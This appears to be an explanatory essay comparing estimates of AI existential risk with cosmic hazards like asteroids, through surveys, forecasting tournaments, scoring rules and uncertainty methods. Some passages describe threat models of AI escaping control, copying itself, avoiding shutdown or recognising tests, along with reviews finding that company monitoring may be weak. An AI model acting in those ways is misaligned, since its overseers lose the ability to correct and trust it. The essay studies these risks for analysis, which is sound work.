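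|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each row of defence, which becomes a factor of 6,561 in the risk of destruction. (Cappelen and colleagues write that the optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely. In fact the optimist thinks it about three times as likely, at 99.99% against 34%.)

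Cappelen and colleagues regard the strong optimist's view as unreasonable and put the risk at 5% or more. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus saves humanity. To keep the total risk under 5%, alignment or oversight must then work more than 75% of the time in the remaining cases. They doubt that anyone can be so confident. The whole world would have to agree to a ban, and every country would have a reason to cheat. Oversight depends on people and off-switches that sometimes fail, and small chances of failure add up over time. Even a perfectly safe system might not help for long, since its developers would be tempted to build a more powerful one.

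Cappelen and colleagues use "over time" to mean a few thousand years. Their definition of destruction also includes a drastic, lasting fall in population or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. In their replies to critics, they stress the long period again and add that countries could also cause extinction over thousands of years.

Natural risk also builds up over 3,000 years, reaching about 0.3% at Ord's rate of 1 in 10,000 per century. The moderate optimist's 6.25% is about 20 times that. Comparing it with Ord's natural risk for a single century would give a ratio of about 600.

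The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that the survival method tends to overstate the risk, because people may overlook ways to survive. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them hostile, in which no single system can take over because the others would stop it. Something similar may explain why no human being has destroyed humanity. Cappelen and colleagues count this case as a kind of oversight. Dung replies that, whatever the case is called, people's estimates of the chance of oversight leave it out if they didn't have it in mind.

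Carlsmith's method may underestimate the risk, because people can overlook ways for things to go wrong. Dung therefore treats estimates from survival stories as an upper limit on the risk and estimates from arguments like Carlsmith's as a lower limit, and recommends using both. If the lower limit is above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

This is a useful check, but the limits are only as accurate as the figures that go into them. If the right figure for Carlsmith's step 3 was 4% instead of 40%, his "lower limit" was ten times too high. Both methods also multiply the probabilities of the conditions for disaster, so someone who answers 50% to every question gets a risk of 6.25% from four survival stories and 1.6% from six steps.

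### Looking for similar cases

Good forecasters often start from a base rate and then adjust it. AI has no base rate of its own, but it resembles some things that have one. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected reference classes that might include superhuman AI and used them to estimate the chance of human extinction within 50 years.

| Reference class | What the figure measures | Average | Highest |
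|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Share of other species it drives extinct | 6.7% | 67% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| AI accidents so far | Chance of one that kills 8 billion people | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0.06% |

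The average in the first row is over a thousand times the average in the last row. Freitas-Groff's overall range for extinction by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

The first reference class is a version of the argument from humans and other animals that Ord also used. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans arrived. But other great apes are intelligent too, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions that they had caused, so the average share across the eight great ape species is about 6%. Averaging across all primates, of which there are about 450 species, lowers it to 0.1%. The estimate therefore depends on whether AI is more like a human or a typical monkey, which can't be settled by counting species.

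No earlier invention has caused human extinction, so there are no extinctions to count. Freitas-Groff used a standard formula that assumes little about the risk beforehand and gives a probability of 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1) after *n* harmless cases. Seven threatening inventions would give 6.25%, and 81 would give 0.6%. A short record raises the result, as it does with Baum's figure for nuclear weapons. The result also depends on a judgment about which inventions would have seemed threatening at the time.

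The result also depends on how the classes are averaged. Their ordinary average is 3.75%, while their geometric mean, which gives more weight to low figures, is 0.03%. (For two estimates of 10% and 0.001%, the ordinary average is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%.) Freitas-Groff reports both, giving the most weight to the class of capable species and the next most to other alleged extinction threats, and invites readers to change these weights.

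The same exercise gives much higher figures for AI control than for extinction. On average, the reference classes suggest that superhuman AI would end up with about 16% to 26% of the resources now available to humans. This would not necessarily be a disaster, since people might be better off with AI systems running part of the economy.

### Should AI share a class with asteroids?

The class of alleged extinction threats includes asteroids, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, so it is directly relevant to comparing AI with cosmic hazards. The average probability for the class is about 1 in 19,000 over 50 years.

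Freitas-Groff gives two reasons to use this reference class. First, the belief that AI could cause extinction rests mostly on arguments, and this class shows how likely extinction usually is when people argue that something could cause it and somebody then works out the probability. Second, extinction is hard to bring about, since practically everyone has to die at around the same time, so a forecaster might start from a very low probability whatever the cause.

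The main objection to using the class average for AI is that an AI system with a goal could look for survivors, or at least prevent them from interfering, while an asteroid could not. Freitas-Groff therefore thinks the average is probably too low for AI. It could also be too high, because the class includes only threats that researchers have examined closely enough to estimate, and the case for AI risk may not merit inclusion.

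The class also includes estimates for hazards that are not cosmic, such as biological weapons, nuclear war, climate change and nanotechnology, and biological weapons account for most of the average. Some of the cosmic entries appear to be a hundred times too high. Freitas-Groff lists a yearly chance of 1 in 5 million for a dangerous supernova and 1 in 2.5 million for a dangerous gamma-ray burst, which are about the rates that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give per century. Correcting these entries would hardly change the average, because they contribute so little to it.

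The bigger problem is that the reasoning is circular. Anyone who starts by assuming that AI is about as dangerous as an asteroid will find that the two risks are similar, unless other evidence changes the estimate. The class can give a starting point to someone who knows nothing else about AI, but it isn't independent evidence about which danger is greater.

### Asking AI researchers

Surveys combine many people's judgements, and Beard and colleagues found that they were the most common way to estimate the risk from AI. In principle, individual errors cancel out when enough people answer, but only if they think independently. That is doubtful in a field whose members often know each other, especially when the organisers hand out the questions at a conference.

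In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reports answers from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those they contacted. Different groups saw different versions of the question about extinction.

One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. A second group estimated the chance of the same outcome within the next 100 years, and its median was also 5%. A third group estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause this outcome. The median was 10%, even though this event is narrower than the first and so can't be more likely. Perhaps the wording gave people a specific story to imagine.

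The averages were roughly 14% to 19%, much higher than the medians, because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. A single number therefore can't summarize what AI researchers believe.

The low response rate is another weakness. If half of the 15% who replied gave a probability of at least 5%, they make up only about one in 13 of the people contacted. The rest may well hold similar views, but people who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer questions about it. Expertise in building AI systems also only partly qualifies someone to answer, since the question is also about governments, wars and how people respond to accidents.

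Beard and colleagues point out that multiplying the median answers to separate survey questions can produce a risk estimate that hardly anyone in the group believes. Suppose three people estimate the chance that someone builds superintelligent AI, and then the chance that it causes extinction if it exists. The first says 90% and 10%, the second 50% and 50%, and the third 10% and 90%. Both medians are 50%, and multiplying them gives 25%. But multiplying each person's own two estimates gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

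### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Beard and colleagues recommended that researchers use more structured methods, particularly for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute used such a method in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had track records of accuracy on short-term questions, and 80 experts on AI and other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then explained their reasoning in teams and tried to persuade one another. The institute defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

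The organisers could not wait until 2100 to find out who was right, and could not have paid anyone if humanity had gone extinct, so they rewarded participants partly for predicting what other participants would say. This encourages participants to think carefully about each other's arguments, but it cannot correct a mistake that they all share.

The AI experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes, both experts and superforecasters gave about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000.

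These figures are unusually good for comparing the two dangers because the definition, date and procedure were the same for both. The superforecasters made AI about 95 times as likely as natural causes to end humanity, and the experts about 750 times. The two groups agreed about natural causes, but the experts' estimate for AI was eight times as high as the superforecasters'. We would expect this pattern if physical records limit the range of reasonable estimates for natural causes, although part of the agreement may come from reading the same few sources.

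Both groups therefore rated AI a far greater risk than natural hazards. The experts' AI figure may be biased because they had chosen to work on AI. That objection doesn't apply to the superforecasters, whose ratio of AI risk to natural risk is lower but still close to a hundred.

### Eight weeks of disagreement

The tournament did not show why the two groups disagreed, so the Institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The worried participants were all experts, recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good.

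The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and arguing with each other. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31. At the start, the median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25% in the worried group and 0.1% among the sceptics. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said that something other than the discussions had changed their minds.

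The organisers picked people because they disagreed, so the estimates of 20% and 0.12% are not typical of experts and superforecasters respectively. The project is more useful for finding out what the disagreement was about. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so it was not a simple misunderstanding. The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would do better than humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work, and the worried group gave 88%.

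The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. In Freitas-Groff's terms, the two groups had chosen different reference classes. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and thought killing every human would remain difficult. The worried group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans on most continents.

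They also disagreed about how far to trust arguments with many steps, and the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments reveal much about the future. A commenter on the Institute's summary suggested that this difference may come from the positions themselves, because someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to the past, while someone who expects a break has to explain how it would happen. Another commenter replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, even when there is a good excuse for making them.

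Each group also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would close the gap between the groups by only about 5% on average. Most of the disagreement is about things that nobody can check by 2030.

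The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human wellbeing within the next thousand years. The worried group gave this a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. Despite their low figures for 2100, many of the sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high. Even 0.12% by 2100 is about 12 times Ord's figure for all natural hazards over a whole century.

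### Following experts over time

In late 2025, the Institute published the first results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly questions more than 300 specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public, over several years. Most of the early questions were about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. On average, the experts gave about a 23% chance to the fastest of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Unlike a single survey, the panel can show whose short-term forecasts come true. But its early results are much more relevant to the first two of Carlsmith's steps than to the other four.

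## Are the AI estimates reliable enough to rank risks?

The probabilities that people give for an AI catastrophe are far higher than those for cosmic hazards, but they come from judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on these estimates. They do not object to forecasting as an academic exercise or to companies using it, but they worry about a government restricting people's freedom, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, because of a number that nobody can justify to the people affected.

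Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. Insurers have to choose which drivers to count, but the choice might change their estimate by only about 20%. Political events are harder to classify. In 2015, a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Human extinction caused by AI is harder still. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The averages of the reference classes that Freitas-Groff collected differed more than a thousandfold, which supports their objection.

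A forecaster could instead deduce the probability from a theory. Some researchers have tried to predict when general AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that is right, a forecaster can't deduce from it whether people would stay in control.

That leaves personal judgement, and the estimates vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of estimates for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12% among AI experts and from practically zero to 1% among superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons the participants gave and found mostly speculation, such as a scenario in which an AI cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipes out humanity.

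Estimates of AI risk can vary widely and still support a ranking. An AI expert who put the risk at 0.25% was still about 60 times above the tournament's median of 0.004% for natural causes. But at least a quarter of the superforecasters gave AI figures so close to zero that some of them may have considered natural causes the greater risk.

### Why asteroids are an exception

Narayanan and Kapoor accept calculated probabilities for asteroids because an impact is a purely physical event. Scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact it would take to ruin agriculture worldwide.

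Extrapolation doesn't always work this well, even with plenty of data. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, gives the example of terrorism. Researchers compiled over 13,000 attacks and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and the frequency of attacks. Extending that relationship to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause human extinction within 50 years. Titotal advises readers not to take this figure seriously. The death tolls in the data differ by a factor of about a thousand, and the extrapolation covers a further factor of ten million. A slight bend in the trend line could make the answer a thousand times smaller, and the slope had already changed over the years. Asteroid researchers are in a better position because they have counted most of the large asteroids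 directly, and asteroids aren't affected by changes in technology or politics.

The exception is narrower than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. The steps from impact to catastrophe and extinction depend on judgement, just as the AI estimates do. But however badly people coped with an impact, the risk could not be higher than the chance of the impact itself, which is about 1 in 120,000 over the next century for asteroids wider than 1 km, based on the measured impact rate. Nobody has measured anything that sets a similar upper limit on the risk from AI.

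A reader commenting on the essay raised another difference. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody acts, and then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because if nobody acts there is no AI, and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. Analysts can still compare the risk under two different policies, so the commenter went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for AI policy. But a single figure for "the risk from AI" leaves out what a government most needs to know, which is how the risk differs between policies.

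### Can a track record show whom to trust?

People often trust forecasters who can't fully explain their reasoning, because they have been right before. To measure this, researchers use a scoring rule, which turns a probability and an outcome into a number. Two are common:

- The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.
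- The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better.

Someone who gives an event a 70% chance gets a logarithmic score of −0.36 if it happens and −1.20 if it doesn't. The Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.49.

Both rules barely punish a forecaster for exaggerating a rare risk. Suppose one person says 1% and another says 1 in a million.

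| Forecast | Logarithmic score, no event | Brier score, no event | Logarithmic score, event | Brier score, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 | 0.0001 | −4.6 | 0.98 |
| 1 in a million | −0.000001 | 0.000000000001 | −13.8 | 0.999998 |

If the true probability is 1 in a million, the first forecaster's estimate is 10,000 times too high, but it will almost certainly lose them only a hundredth of a point. Luck on a single ordinary question changes a forecaster's score by far more.

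Narayanan and Kapoor turn this into a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, answer questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both know every true probability. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. F is therefore the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F's record to show this with 95% confidence.

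G's answer is wrong only for the one event in a hundred whose true probability is below 1%. Under the logarithmic rule, F's average advantage is about 0.0025 points on these events, or 0.000025 points over all the questions. Luck gives individual scores a variance of about 0.1, so it typically shifts an average of *N* scores by about √(0.1/*N*). That shift falls to 0.000025 when *N* is about 160 million. Under the Brier rule, F's advantage is only about 0.00000033 points per question, so *N* has to be about 900 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor round these values of *N* to a hundred million and a trillion. If G never goes below some small probability ε, the number of forecasts needed grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier rule.

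However, these huge numbers apply only if F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, they get identical scores on 99% of them, so the luck there cancels out and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. If all the questions are about events with a true probability below 1%, somewhat more than 1,000 are enough. Cruder exaggeration is even easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events. If the forecasts are right, about three of the events should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. If the true probabilities are 1 in a million, almost certainly none will.

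Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable", though they are right that existing records don't detect it, because forecasters rarely answer hundreds of questions about very unlikely events. Even a better record would not fully answer their other objection, that skill at forecasting one kind of event may not carry over to another. An excellent record on elections would not convince anyone that aliens will land within a year. Similarly, someone who judges the risk of floods and earthquakes accurately might still exaggerate the risk from AI.

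They also point out that the logarithmic rule penalizes forecasts that are too low much more heavily. Anyone who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens. They suggest that an unsure forecaster will therefore report a figure from the high end of their range. In a footnote, they say more carefully that the rules reward people for reporting the average of the range, which a few high values can pull well above the middle. It is debatable whether this is a bias, since an expected value calculation also needs the average.

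### How accurate were the tournament's forecasts?

The organisers checked the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by September 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants had clearly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
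|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters, who were also less worried about extinction. One cause, faster progress than expected, probably explains all four results. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but given the likely shared cause, odds closer to 2.5 to 1, the ratio of the averages, are more reasonable.

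This doesn't mean the experts are right about extinction. Progress on mathematics tests mostly concerns whether people can build advanced AI, and even the sceptics in the Institute's later project expected that they would. Participants also overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they actually did.

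Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended current trends. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, which is some evidence for combining judgements.

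Participants' accuracy had practically no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The most accurate were not consistently more or less worried about extinction than the least accurate. With only 38 questions, a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed. For now, nobody can settle the argument about AI by pointing to the better forecasters. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030.

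### How the wording changes the answer

Some of the variation comes from how researchers ask the question. Titotal describes a survey of 912 college graduates by the organisers of the tournament. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The organisers then gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. Titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers a question brings to mind, because asking for a percentage suggests answers above 1% while the lightning example suggests much smaller ones.

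If the risk of extinction from AI is 2%, AI is a far greater danger than an undiscovered asteroid, but if it is 1 in 30 million, the asteroid is the greater danger. But the ratio between the survey's own answers hardly changed. The median for extinction from any cause was 5% in the first format and 1 in 15 million in the second, so the AI figure was 40% of the total in the first and half of it in the second, though ratios of medians are only rough. People's ranking of risks may therefore be much more stable than their numbers, as long as they judge every risk in the same way. That condition isn't met when someone compares a survey answer about AI with a measured rate for asteroids.

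People can also overestimate a risk because they are trying to be modest about what they know. Titotal imagines a friend who knows little about supervolcanoes and says it would be overconfident to put the chance of an eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years below 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. The friend treats ignorance as a reason to choose a middling probability, and would do the same for any unlikely event.

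The philosopher David Thorstad has argued in a series of blog posts that prominent estimates of existential risk are exaggerated. He says the arguments behind them are often much too weak to support such large numbers, and that figures gain authority as writers repeat them. Titotal describes how this could happen. A well-known thinker guesses 5% for some new danger, a few others read it and stay close to it, and soon 5% is the moderate position in the community. If the first guess had been 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead. The tournament may have made this worse. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that future participants, who may again be rewarded for predicting each other's answers, will start from the published medians.

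Figures for cosmic hazards also get distorted when people repeat them, as Stern's use of Salotti's average showed, but anyone can find such errors by checking the original calculations. AI estimates usually can't be checked this way because they began as someone's guess.

Thorstad's criticism is strongest against people who treat many similar estimates as separate pieces of evidence. It doesn't show that the true risk is low, since a community can just as easily copy a figure that is too low.

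### Can governments do without a number?

A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2024 that the alternative to probabilities is usually vaguer language. Officials vary widely in how they interpret words such as "negligible" or "very unlikely". Probabilities also make it easier to see how opinion changes. In December 2021, forecasters on the site put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34%. Before the invasion began on 24 February, the estimate rose to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing directly contradictory claims.

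The Ukraine example shows that forecasts of unusual events can be useful, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of geopolitical events and AI milestones. Forecasters could use troop movements as evidence about Ukraine, and people could check the forecast within weeks.

A stronger reply is that a government may find a very solid case that an asteroid impact is extremely unlikely less useful than speculative arguments about a much larger risk. This is right in that a risk can be known precisely and still be small. But speculative arguments are useful only if some of them are good enough to justify an estimate above the one for asteroids.

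The other common reply is that every decision implies a probability anyway. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would reduce the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people by a tenth. If a government values each life at $1 million, the measure is worth the money when the risk is above 1 in 80,000. A government that turns it down is acting as though the risk is lower than that, unless it doubts that the measure would work.

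A measure with the same effect that costs $10 trillion is worth the money only if the risk is above 1.25%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both far above the first threshold, but they are on opposite sides of this one. So the estimates may be good enough to justify cheap precautions but useless for deciding on very expensive ones. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend choosing policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

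They make some probabilistic forecasts themselves, such as that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They also mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They thought that was about a thousand times too high for the label, which puts their cut-off near 0.015%. Another commenter on the essay asked why, if the forecasts are so unreliable, governments should not also make sure their policies would work if the risk is high.

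Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. This is a reasonable political view, but it can't be used to determine which risk is greater.

### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he proposes reporting two numbers alongside the probability.

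Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three. A third of the sides you have seen have a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable probability of rolling one. But only one side out of six definitely has a star, so the evidence in favour amounts to 1/6, which he calls Belief. Two sides definitely have no star, so at most four of the six could have one. This 4/6 is Plausibility, which is 1 minus the evidence against. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three sides you have not seen.

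He writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to 1, [*C*, *N*, *I*]. *C* is certainty that the event will happen, *N* is certainty that it won't, and *I* is ignorance. Then

Belief = *C*

Plausibility = *C* + *I* = 1 − *N*

probability = *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*)

Two people can give the same probability and mean quite different things by it.

| Case | [*C*, *N*, *I*] | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
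|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| AI catastrophe, no ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| AI catastrophe, great ignorance | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

The person in the second row claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely. The person in the third row has hardly any evidence either way. A government might respond to the second answer with safety measures and to the third by funding research, but it can't tell the two answers apart if both people only say 25%.

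Lohn also shows that the worried and sceptical groups in the Institute's 2023 project could have had the same Belief, even though their medians began at 25% and 0.1%. If both gave the evidence for a catastrophe a weight of 0.0005, they would disagree only about the strength of the evidence against it. He doubts this was the case, given the reasons each group offered, but nobody had asked the questions that would settle it.

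Lohn doesn't discuss asteroids, but his method is easy to apply to the chance that one wider than 1 km permanently ruins humanity's prospects in the next century. Surveys leave a chance of about 1 in 120,000 that an asteroid that large hits the Earth in that time. If nobody knows anything about what would follow an impact, *C* is zero, *N* is about 0.999992 and *I* is about 0.000008. Plausibility is only 1 in 120,000, because ignorance about the consequences matters only if there is an impact. Allowing for a 1 in 1,000 chance that the surveys are badly flawed raises plausibility to roughly 1 in 105,000, if humanity's long survival still limits the risk in that case.

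In Lohn's illustration, Plausibility for AI is about 50% for the sceptics and nearly 100% for the worried group, so even the sceptics' figure is some 50,000 times the one for asteroids. But Plausibility reflects how much people can rule out. Anything that nobody has studied, including the alien landing, has a Plausibility of 100%, so a high value isn't enough to put AI first. Belief doesn't give a clear ranking either, because it depends on whether arguments such as the analogy with other species count as evidence, which is what people disagreed about in the first place.

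Another problem is that the probability formula assumes the unknown part would divide between catastrophe and safety in the same proportion as the known part. The 25% in the third row of the table therefore depends entirely on 0.4% of the total weight. Dividing the unknown part evenly would give about 50% from the same three numbers. In the asteroid case, the formula gives exactly zero, which is not a sensible estimate.

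Combining several people's answers is harder still. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and have no view on the remainder, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the remainder to certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming. He also admits that experts have had more practice with probabilities, and that his numbers are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. The simplest part of his proposal, asking anyone who gives a probability how strong the evidence is for and against it, may be the most useful.

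### What tests of AI systems add

Tests of real systems can replace some of this ignorance with data. In one experiment that Lohn cites, AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. This frequency was measured, but the experiment doesn't show how far real leaders would follow such advice.

AI companies now use tests like these to assess risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe because they have aims their developers did not intend (misalignment). It argues that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that other safeguards would probably catch many of the remaining problems. From these claims, it concludes that the risk is low. The company had called the risk very low in February, according to The Next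 Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

In October, METR, which tests AI systems, published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They had much less faith in the safeguards and the training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could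 have vetoed its publication, but removed nothing.

This is better evidence than a survey answer because it is about systems that exist. It makes an AI catastrophe in the summer of 2026 look unlikely. It is much weaker evidence about the next hundred years, mainly because the reassurance depends on the models being weak, and companies are working to make them more capable. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

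Future tests may also be harder to interpret. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic lists as limitations that abilities may change suddenly as models get bigger, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. She adds that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for a period of months, because nobody knows whether AI that improves itself will suddenly become much more capable.

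Even very good tests of AI systems could leave a large risk over a century. Suppose a company could show every six months that the risk for the next six months was below 0.1%, which is more than any company can show today. A constant risk just under that limit would add up to about 18% over the 200 periods in a century. Astronomers can rule out an impact by a particular asteroid for a hundred years because it will still be the same asteroid, on an orbit they can calculate, whereas most of the AI systems that people will use in the coming century do not exist yet.

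## What changes when every uncertain number is given a range?

The asteroid formula and Carlsmith's six steps both multiply single best guesses, although nobody knows most of those numbers precisely. Modellers call this parameter uncertainty. A common way to deal with it is to give each number a range. A computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times, which produces a spread of possible answers instead of one.

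In 2018 three Oxford researchers used this method to argue that the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens, had never been a paradox. A health economist later used it to argue that the risk from AI is probably below 3%. The first argument is much better than the second, for a fairly simple mathematical reason.

### The missing aliens

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues why nobody had seen any sign of other civilizations, given how many stars there are. People usually approach the question with the Drake equation:

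N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the expected number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy. R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the share of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. f_l is the share of habitable planets where life appears, f_i is the share of those where it becomes intelligent, and f_c is the share of intelligent civilizations that others could detect. L is the number of years a civilization stays detectable.

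Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, use an invented example to show what goes wrong when each uncertain number is given only a single best guess. Suppose the chance of a civilization at any one star is the product of nine numbers, and the best guess for each is 0.1. The product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations. A galaxy with none would be astonishing, because the chance of that is 3.7 × 10^−44.

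Now suppose each of the nine numbers could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. The average of each is still 0.1 and the average number of civilizations is still 100, but the simulated galaxy is empty 21% of the time. A few draws with large values keep the average high, while the expected number of civilizations is below about nine in half of all draws.

Sandberg and colleagues then did this for the real equation in two ways. First, they collected published estimates of each factor and combined them at random, for example pairing one researcher's star formation rate with another's share of planets with life. Second, they chose their own range for each factor.

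| | Published estimates, recombined | Their own ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Average N | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median N | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that we are alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

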